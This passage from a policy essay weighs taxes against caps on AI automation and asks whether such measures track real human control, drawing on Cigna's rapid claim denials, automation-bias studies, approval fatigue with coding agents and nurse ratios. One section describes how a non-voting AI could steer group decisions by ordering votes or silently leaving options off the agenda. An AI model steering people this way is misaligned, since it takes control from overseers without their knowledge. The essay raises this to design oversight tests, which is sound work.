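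If σ² = 4 and C″ = 2, a typical error is 2 (the square root of 4), and firms under a tax respond to it by changing the amount of human work by one unit. Which method is better then depends on B″:

| | B″ = −1 | B″ = −6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average saving because firms can adjust | 1 | 1 |
| Average benefit lost because the amount of human work varies | 0.5 | 3 |
| Advantage of a tax | +0.5 | −2 |

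A tax is better when the value of human work changes little from one unit to the next, and a cap is better when it changes sharply around a certain amount. Weitzman's example of a sharp change is a river that becomes unfit for swimming when pollution reaches a certain level.

Loss of control might have a similar tipping point. Suppose a country's hospitals could cope with a failure of their AI systems only if people normally did at least 30% of the work. A tax that left people doing 28% would save money but fail at its main purpose, so a cap would be safer.

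The case for a cap is weaker if nobody knows where the tipping point is. Suppose it is equally likely to lie anywhere between a 20% and a 60% share of human work. Each extra percentage point of human work within that range then lowers the chance of being below the tipping point by the same 2.5 percentage points, so B″ is zero and the formula gives a tax an advantage of 1. But a government that thought the danger serious enough to avoid the whole range would again prefer a cap, because it could require 60% and be sure of getting it.

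Uncertainty about the benefits of human work affects the formula only if those benefits rise and fall with the costs, which they might well do. As AI improves, keeping people becomes more expensive, but it may also become more important, because fewer firms would otherwise need anyone. A tax lets firms automate more just when this happens. Weitzman corrects for this by subtracting the covariance of marginal costs and benefits, divided by C″. In the first example, a covariance of 1 would cancel the tax's advantage.

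A tax can also go badly wrong when many tasks are about equally easy to automate. Suppose an insurer pays $12 to settle a claim with staff and $1 to settle it with AI. A tax of $11.50 per automated claim keeps every claim with the staff. If the cost of AI then falls 13-fold in a year, in line with Roodman and Bye's estimate, automation saves $11.92 per claim before tax. That is more than the tax, so the insurer automates every claim. Weitzman notes that setting prices seems to be a disastrous choice far more often than setting quantities.

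A tax works better, however, when a government regulates many firms whose costs are unrelated. Unexpected changes in their costs partly cancel out, and the firms that can keep human work most cheaply keep most of it. With ten such firms, the result in the second example changes from −2 to +0.7, which favors a tax. If the firms' costs have a correlation of 0.8, the result is −1.46, which still clearly favors a cap. Firms that buy AI from the same few developers probably have strongly related costs.

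### What economists' robot taxes are for

Economists have calculated the best tax on robots in several models, and the rates are low. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models an economy in which people choose a routine or non-routine occupation before they start work and can't switch later. Robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive, so cheaper robots widen the wage gap. The government wants to help routine workers but can see only people's earnings, not their occupations. If it is too generous to low earners, non-routine workers can work fewer hours and collect the same benefits. A robot tax narrows the wage gap and makes this less tempting.

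The best tax in this model is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the one after. It then falls to zero, because the workers who chose routine jobs before automation took off have retired, and a lasting tax would discourage young people from learning other skills. Automation raises total tax revenue in the model, so the results do not support Bill Gates's argument that a robot tax should replace the revenue lost when routine jobs disappear.

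Costinot and Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, make fewer assumptions about how the economy works. They allow for many kinds of households and derive formulas that a government could fill in with evidence on how robots affect wages. MIT Economics' *Should we tax robots?* reports that the best tax is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. Costinot and Werning also show that the best tax may fall as automation advances and inequality grows. *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2018) similarly finds that the tax becomes negligible as robots get cheaper.

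Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that the United States taxes labor at about 25% and equipment and software at about 5%, which encourages firms to automate tasks even when machines do them barely better than workers. They calculate that the best taxes on labor and capital would raise employment by 4.02% and make an automation tax unnecessary. They recommend such a tax only if the government can't adopt the best ones. The Tax Foundation objects, in *Increasing the tax burden on automation hurts workers*, that this reasoning leaves out the productive work people can do after a machine takes over a task such as checkout.

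None of these models addresses human control, so their rates are a poor guide to a tax meant to protect it. A 5.1% tax adds $5,100 to the price of a $100,000 machine and deters only firms that expected to gain less than that. A tax meant to keep institutions dependent on people would also probably have to rise as less human work remained, whereas one that helps today's routine workers can end when they retire.

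### Taxes on tokens, computing and layoffs

Politicians have proposed many ways to tax AI. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, sorts them by what they tax and who pays. The ones closest to a cap on automation each miss some automated work:

| Tax | Who pays | Automated work it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token tax | AI companies and business users | Work by models that firms run themselves |
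| Data center electricity tax | Data center operators | Work on personal computers |
| Robot tax | Employers | Software, if the law covers only machines |
| Layoff tax | Employers | Work at new firms that never hired people for it |

By June 2026, American progressives were proposing taxes on tokens and on the energy that data centers use, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). The most detailed bill is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which three House Democrats introduced on August 7. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a press release from lead sponsor Rep. Greg Casar, says large AI companies would pay tax on the value of the tokens they sell or on their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher. The rate would rise with unemployment. Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026)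 reports that the money would create jobs in fields such as housing construction and child care.

In September, Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill to tax the AI and digital advertising businesses of the largest technology companies. The revenue would pay for worker programs and higher unemployment benefits (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*). Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first. No federal tax on tokens seems to be in force.

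These bills are mainly about jobs and revenue. *Position* (2026) argues for a token tax, a surcharge on model use that the seller collects at the point of sale. The paper comes closer to the concerns behind a cap, because it lists gradual disempowerment among the risks that such a tax could reduce. It also argues that governments could enforce the tax by auditing AI systems as well as through ordinary tax audits.

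### A tax also needs a unit

Taxing automated decisions requires defining a decision, just as capping them does. Suppose a government charges $2 for each loan decision that a machine makes. In the earlier example, a bank's model settled 9,000 applications alone, and staff followed its recommendation in another 950. The bank would owe $18,000 if the tax counts only the results the model issued itself, and $19,900 if it also counts the recommendations that staff followed. It would owe nothing if the board's lending policy counts as the only decision.

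A government can avoid this question by taxing something else, but then it has to define what it is taxing. Rebelo and colleagues call anything a robot if it replaces routine workers and makes other workers more productive. That is precise enough for an economic model, but a tax inspector can't tell from an invoice whether office software fits the definition. Casar's bill has a similar difficulty with open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves. A company running one would pay the tax only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, and many companies would say they were using it to improve their service.

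Providers already count tokens, so tokens seem easier to define, but *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) objects that a provider can redefine them. Doubling the average length of a token would halve the count for the same text. Casar's bill partly protects against this, because a company that reported fewer tokens would still owe tax on its revenue. But revenue is an even looser measure of delegation than tokens, since it can fall while AI use grows.

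A tax may even require more measurement than a cap. Weitzman points out that a price is at a serious disadvantage when a regulator can easily check whether a firm has met a standard but can't easily measure how much it produces. In his example, an inspector at an open-pit mine can see whether the owner has installed pollution controls but can't record how much pollutant seeps into the ground. Similarly, an inspector enforcing a ban on automated mortgage refusals needs to find only one to prove a violation, while a tax collector has to count them all to work out the tax.

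However, small counting mistakes matter less under a tax. If a bank overlooks 1% of its automated decisions, it underpays by 1%. Under a cap, the same mistake could turn a breach into compliance, as a tiny change in the weight of a mortgage did in an earlier example.

### What happened when exchanges charged for messages

Stock exchanges have tested charges on a highly automated activity. High-frequency traders send exchanges huge numbers of orders and cancel or change most of them within moments. In 2012, traders in Norway, Italy and Canada began to face charges for this traffic. Two of the three charges depended on the order-to-trade ratio, the number of orders a firm sends for each trade it makes:

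| | Oslo | Italy | Canada |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free allowance | 70 orders per trade over a month | 100 orders per trade each day | None |
| Charge | 0.05 kroner per message above the allowance | €0.01 to €0.025 per order above it, up to €1,000 a day | About C$0.00022 per message |
| Main exemptions | Orders that stay for over a second; changes that improve price or volume | None | None |
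| Message traffic | Average ratio fell from 24.4 to 16.7 in a year | Ratio fell from between 30 and 200 to 10 or less | Down about 30% |
| Market quality | No harm found | 20% to 30% fewer shares on offer | Gap between buying and selling prices up 9% |

In Oslo, most of the drop in the average ratio came before the fee. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018) found in *Throttling hyperactive robots* that the average was already down to 17.3 in the spring of 2012, and that its drop to 16.7 that autumn could be chance. But over the same months the ratio for the largest companies' shares fell from 27.8 to 20.3, and traders with very high ratios cut them sharply, so the fee probably affected the traders it was aimed at.

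The Italian fee had a much larger effect, even though it was cheap for the heaviest users. A firm that placed 300,000 orders and made 1,000 trades in a day would have exceeded its allowance by 200,000 orders and owed €2,000, but the daily maximum reduced this to €1,000 and made any further orders free. Yet firms cut their orders so much that the fee soon raised almost no money. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, suspect that the few firms affected feared stricter measures from the regulator. If so, the fee worked more like an informal cap than a tax.

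The industry's regulator introduced Canada's charge to recover the cost of monitoring the market. At the rate for April 2012, a million messages cost only about C$220, but traders didn't know the rate in advance because it depended on how many messages everyone sent. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, attribute part of the strong response to this uncertainty. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) found that high-frequency traders sent about 20% fewer messages after the charge took effect.

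Many of the messages that disappeared in Canada had been useful. Some high-frequency traders are market makers, which offer to buy and sell at prices they constantly update. When updates became more expensive, the market makers protected themselves by offering worse prices, so large institutions paid more to trade immediately. Small investors didn't, but they did worse on orders that waited for a particular price.

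Jørgensen and colleagues think that Oslo avoided such harm because it exempted messages that help other traders. A token tax could similarly exempt the tokens that one AI system uses to check another's work, although companies would then label as much of their work as they could "checking". Oslo's exchange didn't have to rely on traders' descriptions, because every order passed through its own computers, which recorded how long each one lasted. It also refused to count trades worth less than 500 kroner, so traders couldn't improve their ratios with tiny ones. A regulator of automated decisions would rarely have such good information.

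The results show that a modest charge can change what automated systems do within weeks. The studies measured trading costs and volumes, so they don't show whether people followed or controlled the markets any better afterwards.

### Combining a tax and a cap

A government can cap the total amount of automation and let companies trade permits for it. Suppose two insurers each have permits for 500,000 automated claims a year. Automation saves the first insurer $10 per claim and the second $2. If the first buys all of the second's permits at $5 each, it gains $2.5 million and the second gains $1.5 million, while the total stays at one million automated claims a year. Weitzman considers tradable permits better in theory than a fixed limit for each firm.

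But the second insurer now settles every claim by hand, and the first may have nobody left who understands its claims. That is acceptable if the cap is only meant to preserve a certain number of jobs in the industry, but not if each insurer needs people who can step in. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. Human judgment in insurance doesn't make up for its absence in hospitals, so a government should at least forbid trading between such fields.

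A cap with a price ceiling protects firms from unexpectedly high costs. The government issues a fixed number of permits but promises to sell more at a set price, for example $8 per claim. If automation saves firms less than $8 per claim, the cap holds. If AI improves and the saving rises to $11, firms buy extra permits and the cap becomes a tax. This is sensible when a little more automation does only a little more harm. It would be dangerous near a tipping point, because firms could buy their way past the cap just when they most wanted to exceed it. A second limit, beyond which no permits were sold at any price, would help if the government knew roughly where to set it.

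A tax that rises past a threshold is more promising for that situation. Suppose an insurer pays no tax on the first 60% of claims it automates, $5 on each claim between 60% and 80%, and $20 on each one above 80%. If automation saves $11 per claim, the insurer stops at 80%. It still stops there if cheaper AI raises the saving to $11.92, the change that made the flat tax of $11.50 ineffective. The higher rate also reflects the growing value of human work as less of it remains. Italy's fee rose in steps too, but its daily maximum removed the effect on the heaviest users.

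The thresholds in this example are shares of all claims, so the insurer could pad its count of claims handled by people, as it could under a share cap. If auditors caught only some of the padding, the amount it paid would at least change gradually with its true level of automation.

### Who pays and who moves away

AI companies would probably pass part of a token tax on to customers. Customers with no good alternative would bear most of that part, while others could switch to smaller models or run their own. A tax on employers would fall directly on the firms that automate, but governments would have to collect it from many more taxpayers. A cap also costs companies money, because it prevents them from making some savings, but nobody receives that money unless the government sells permits.

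Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, argues that very high tax rates would shift AI development offshore instead of stopping it. But *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* argues that a country that imports AI services, such as the United Kingdom, can tax the value those services create at home, wherever the servers are. A cap on automated decisions about a country's residents could also apply regardless of where the servers are. This argument is less reassuring for the United States, because many of the developers are based there and could move. Neither the tax nor the cap would stop an insurer's customers from buying from a foreign rival.

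Evidence from the exchanges also suggests that small charges need not drive business away. Traders could buy and sell many Norwegian shares in Stockholm or on other platforms, but Jørgensen and colleagues found no sign that the fee weakened Oslo's position. In Italy, rival platforms didn't pick up the lost activity, and the total number of shares on offer across all platforms fell. A tax high enough to stop automation would give companies a much stronger reason to leave.

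Within a country, a tax is probably easier to adopt than a cap because it raises money that a government can promise to voters. But the government could come to depend on that money. Ramzanali reports that about three quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor. If taxes on automation replaced taxes on labor, the government would depend less on people's work and would lose revenue whenever it restricted machines. This is one of the dangers in the gradual-disempowerment argument, so a tax meant to protect people's influence could weaken it.

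A common tax rate is easier for countries to negotiate because they need to agree on only one number, and each keeps its own revenue. A limit on total computing would force them to divide the total, and every government would want a larger portion. A share cap avoids that dispute because the same 60% can apply everywhere, although countries that had already automated more would have to give up more. *Position* discusses the objection that the leading AI powers could veto a token tax. The same objection applies to a cap.

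A country that agreed to a common tax could quietly give the money back to the companies that paid it. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. A government could collect a tax on tokens in full, then cancel its effect with a new subsidy for each token sold or weaken it with cheaper electricity for data centers. Other countries would have to examine its whole tax and subsidy system to find out. A government can't refund a cap, but it could still cheat by letting its companies undercount their automated decisions.

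## Whether the numbers track human control

A cap can put overseers in place without giving them control. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a workflow can include a person who sees too little, arrives too late, has no practical way to check the work or lacks the authority to stop it. That person would still count as an overseer on a staff list.

### The parts of control

Suppose an insurer's AI agent is about to refuse a valid claim. To prevent the mistake, an overseer has to notice the case, understand that the refusal is wrong, have time to act before it takes effect, have the authority to stop it, and actually change the outcome. Caps register little of this:

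| Part of control | Share cap | Limit on the number of agents | Overseer ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | No | Slightly, since there is less to watch | Partly, for the same reason |
| Understanding | No | No | No |
| Having time | No | No | On average, if the pace of work is known |
| Having authority | Only if a "human decision" requires it | No | Only if the definition of an overseer requires it |
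| Changing the outcome | No | No | No |

With ten agents per overseer, each agent gets at most six minutes of attention an hour. That is two minutes per decision if the agent makes three decisions an hour, but only one second if it makes 360.

More time also helps less when another part of control is weak. Suppose an overseer notices 80% of errors, understands 70% of those and acts in time on 90% of the errors they understand. If every intervention works, the overseer prevents about 50% of all errors. Hiring enough staff to act in time on every error they understand would raise this to 56%. Training that raised understanding from 70% to 90% would instead raise it from 50% to 65%, without changing the overseer ratio.

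### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described PXDX, a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. Software checked each claim against a list of tests and the illnesses for which Cigna would cover them. If the test and the illness didn't match, the claim went to a Cigna doctor to be denied. Internal documents showed that doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files.

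At that speed, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna also saved money by refusing claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews don't prevent anyone from getting care because they take place after treatment.

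If a doctor's signature makes a denial a human decision, the automated share of these Cigna denials was zero. Cigna would also have met any limit on systems per overseer, since several doctors shared one system. A limit on cases per doctor would have exposed the problem, because one doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. An inspector could have checked that limit easily, since Cigna already recorded each doctor's total in a monthly spreadsheet.

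Nobody knows how many of the denials were wrong. Some patients would surely have been refused after a careful review too. Appeals are a poor guide, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. According to a later ProPublica report on a congressional inquiry, patients in a different Cigna program, which covers older Americans, appealed about one in five refusals to authorize treatment in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all refusals may be much lower.

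Patients sued Cigna in 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that a federal judge let part of the case proceed in 2025. Cigna had argued that doctors' use of the software met its plans' requirement that a doctor make the decision. The judge rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge was deciding only whether the patients had a plausible claim, not whether their allegations were true. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies breaking federal benefits law and denies that PXDX is an "algorithm". The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposed new deadlines running into 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

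### Experiments on automation bias

Cigna's doctors had little chance to use their judgment, but people miss machines' mistakes even when they have the information to catch them. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over other evidence.

In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues published an experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Half had a computer aid that was usually right, and all had gauges that were always right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots also made such mistakes, with error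 rates of around 55%, although they could have checked the information they needed.

Experienced overseers catch more of an AI system's errors than beginners do, but they still miss many. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of these ratings wrong on purpose. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for the most experienced. A hospital could replace its most experienced radiologists with beginners and report the same number of scans per person, but the beginners would catch less than half as many of these errors.

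Reviewers could form their own opinion before they see the AI's output. Benjamin Boudreaux, co-author of the RAND model of human agency, does this when using AI, according to RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). But a reviewer who judges every case independently needs nearly as much time as someone working without AI, so companies would save much less. Reviewers could instead judge only a sample of cases this way.

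### How people approve agents' actions

Many AI agents ask for permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people approve them without reading. In a more direct test, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after at least 50 requests.

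The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the fall from 17% to 5% fits other research on fatigue, and real users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission requests turned off.

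Mitchell and colleagues point out that users have to pursue their own goals while supervising the agent. Users are more attentive when the question matters to their work. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. At those rates, a session with one plan and 50 permission requests would have an average rejection rate under 4%, which would hide how often users reject plans.

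Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but step in more often. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports from Anthropic's data that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt 9% of steps, compared with 5% for new users. A regulator who counted approvals would conclude that experienced users had less control, although they may have more.

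Anthropic's automated check also poses a problem for a share cap. If each approved command counts as a human decision, switching to the check moves nearly all of those decisions to a machine. Yet in Anthropic's test, the check stopped more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. Supporters of human control can fairly reply that this measures safety rather than control, and that users now depend on a second AI system to restrain the first. However, people approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so they weren't exercising much control before the switch.

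### What nurse ratios add

Hospitals provide better evidence that a ratio can matter. California has limited the number of patients per nurse since 2004, and the limit on general medical and surgical wards has been five since 2005. Linda Aiken and colleagues surveyed over 22,000 nurses in California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania in 2006 and compared staffing with patients' deaths. They estimated in 2010 that matching California's staffing would have reduced deaths after surgery by 13.9% in New Jersey and 10.6% in Pennsylvania.

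That study compared hospitals at one point in time, and hospitals with more nurses may also have better equipment or management. A 2012 study by Andrew Cook and colleagues instead followed California hospitals before and after the law. Hospitals that had been short of nurses hired more, but their patients didn't do better than others on the study's two safety measures, bedsores and deaths from treatable complications.

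Queensland, Australia, offers a stronger test. In 2016 the state limited wards in certain public hospitals to an average of four patients per nurse during the day and seven at night. Matthew McHugh and colleagues compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 others before and after the change. The odds of dying within 30 days of admission fell by 11% in the hospitals with the limit. They rose by 7% in the others, though that increase could have been chance. Each one-patient reduction per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death. The government didn't choose the hospitals at random, so something else may explain part of the difference, but the before-and-after comparison rules out many lasting differences between hospitals as the cause.

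More attention per patient probably helps because many patients get worse over hours and show signs that a nurse can recognize, such as faster breathing. A nurse with fewer patients checks each one more often and can call a doctor. More attention would likewise help with AI only if problems were visible before they did harm and the overseer could recognize and stop them.

Suppose an overseer checks agents in turn and spends three minutes on each. With 20 agents, a full round takes an hour, and with ten it takes half an hour. The chance of catching a problem depends on how long it stays visible before the damage is done:

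| Warning time | 20 agents per overseer | 10 agents per overseer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 50% | 100% |
| 6 seconds | 0.17% | 0.33% |

Halving the ratio helps a lot in the first case but barely at all in the second, where a mandatory delay would help far more. The calculation doesn't apply to services like Waymo's, where cars signal for help and adding staff mainly shortens the wait.

Patent examination is closer to the paperwork that AI handles. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research showing that when patent examiners are promoted and get fewer hours per application, they search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid. This suggests that time per case matters for reviewing documents too.

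### Whose agreement is needed

Even an attentive overseer may have little influence if other people or machines can settle the matter without them. Moon and Boudreaux model this with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members' agreement settles the outcome, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power. The model tracks which coalitions are decisive, how large the minimal ones are, and how many people and AIs they contain.

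Take a committee of five that decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, and there are ten ways to choose them:

| Members | AI's share of votes | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 people | 0% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 people, 1 AI | 20% | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AIs | 40% | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AIs | 60% | 0 | 9 | 1 |

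Each step raises the AI share by 20 percentage points, but only the last step allows the AIs to decide without any person and prevents people from deciding without an AI. The minimal coalitions have three members throughout, so their size alone would not show this change.

A few AI votes can have a large effect if the AIs always agree, for example because they run on the same model. Suppose two AIs vote together and each of three people is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others. The AIs need only one person's vote for a majority, so they get their way 87.5% of the time with 40% of the votes. A 50% cap on AI votes would allow this.

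In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be one AI or all the members of a human committee that requires unanimity, so a regulator would need to look at who belongs to it. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from AI control: AIs would have to agree to give up power, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions would be costly and complex.

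An AI with no vote can still control the outcome by setting the agenda. Suppose three managers vote on whether to hire staff, outsource the work or automate it. One ranks the options automate, hire, outsource. Another ranks them hire, outsource, automate, and the last ranks them outsource, automate, hire. Two of the three prefer automating to hiring, two prefer hiring to outsourcing, and two prefer outsourcing to automating. If they vote on two options at a time and always choose the one they prefer, the order determines the result:

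| First vote | Winner | Final vote | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hire or outsource | Hire | Hire or automate | Automate |
| Automate or hire | Automate | Automate or outsource | Outsource |
| Outsource or automate | Outsource | Outsource or hire | Hire |

An AI that schedules the votes can get any of the three results, although people cast every vote. Economists have shown that this kind of control extends beyond small examples. Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2002), in *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting*, found that whoever makes the last proposal is effectively a dictator under a variety of natural conditions. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, show that an agenda setter without a vote can have dictatorial power, but only if the setter controls proposals as voting proceeds and the voters' preferences allow such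 manipulation. If all three managers had preferred hiring, no order of votes could have defeated it.

An AI could still leave hiring off the list of options. Boudreaux considers this kind of agenda control the subtlest danger, because people wouldn't know what the AI had excluded. Counting votes would not reveal the omission. A company could have staff prepare their own options for a random sample of decisions, without seeing the AI's list, and check how often the AI had left out an option they would have chosen.

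### Measuring control directly

Regulators could also test whether overseers catch and correct mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, recommends several measures that a company could record. Each of them can mislead:

| Measure | What it helps to show | How a good result can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors caught | Noticing and understanding | The planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
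| Override rate | Whether people change outcomes | People may overrule correct recommendations |
| Time per review | Having time | A file may be open while the reviewer does something else |
| Age of the queue | Having time | Reviewers may clear the queue by approving everything |

The override rate is especially hard to interpret. Suppose a company's AI makes errors in 2% of 10,000 cases, and reviewers catch 60% of them. They overrule the AI 120 times and miss 80 errors. The company then gives the same reviewers 40,000 cases. The AI's error rate stays the same, but the reviewers catch only 15% of the errors, so they still overrule it 120 times but miss 680 errors. The override rate has fallen from 1.2% to 0.3%, which looks as if the AI had become four times as accurate. *Flow-by-Flow* similarly warns that institutions respond to the errors they observe, while the ones they miss grow with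 volume.

The company could measure the difference by planting errors. If it mixed 200 known errors into the cases, reviewers would catch about 120 at first and 30 after the increase, and the estimates would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. The Australian framework suggests using artificial failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses. It also suggests having reviewers with plenty of time establish the right answers for past cases, then comparing those answers with what staff catch under their normal workload. The company should stop planted errors from taking effect even if a reviewer approves them, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands.

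Such tests use reviewers' time. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulated a fraud team that had to audit automated decisions to gather enough evidence to keep automating. In one set of transactions, auditing 5% of them left people reviewing 27.0% of all cases, because the team had too little evidence to automate more. Auditing 10% lowered the total to 23.2%, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%. The best rate differed in other data, so a law that set one audit rate for everyone would waste some companies' time.

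### Limits on reviewers' workload

The Australian framework also recommends a numerical limit, but on the amount of work per reviewer instead of the number of agents. A company would set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, risk tier and period. If the load exceeded that maximum, the company would have to slow the agents down, pause less important ones or add reviewers. The framework gives no figures, so each company would have to find its own, for example by testing how many planted errors reviewers catch at different loads.

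Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day for reviews, and a medium-risk case needs 2 minutes and a high-risk case 20. The reviewer can handle 90 medium-risk and 9 high-risk cases a day. If the agents send 120 medium-risk cases and the same 9 high-risk ones, the work takes seven hours, and the company has to act. The Cigna doctor who denied 121,000 claims in two months could have reviewed about 7,000 in that time at 2 minutes each.

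This limit tracks human control better than a ratio of agents to people because it stays meaningful when agents become faster. Unlike fan-out, it can also be based on how many mistakes reviewers catch. But a company could meet the limit by moving cases to a lower tier or sending fewer to reviewers, so an inspector would still have to examine decisions no person saw. Reviewers also need authority to act on what they find. The powers listed in the framework include stopping an agent, withdrawing its access to tools and reversing its actions.

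### Working with the AI switched off

Overseers have less real authority if their organization can't function without the system they are supposed to stop. *The oversight paradox* proposes asking whether the person in charge could still do the job without the AI. Moon and Boudreaux similarly recommend that organizations test whether they could restore human decision-making.

An insurer could test human control by switching off its AI for a day. If the AI normally settles 9,000 of 10,000 claims a day, staff could not settle all 10,000, and keeping enough people to do so would remove most of the benefit of automation. A fairer test is whether they can find the urgent claims, say 300 of them, decide those correctly and leave the rest until later. An insurer that knows the date can bring in extra staff, so some drills should be unannounced. The insurer would also have to repeat the drills, because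 skills can fade.

To preserve those skills, the Australian framework suggests reserving a proportion of decisions for people, which is a kind of cap on AI's share. An insurer could have staff settle 5% of claims without AI. It should choose those claims at random, because people who handle only simple claims won't learn to recognize mistakes in difficult ones.
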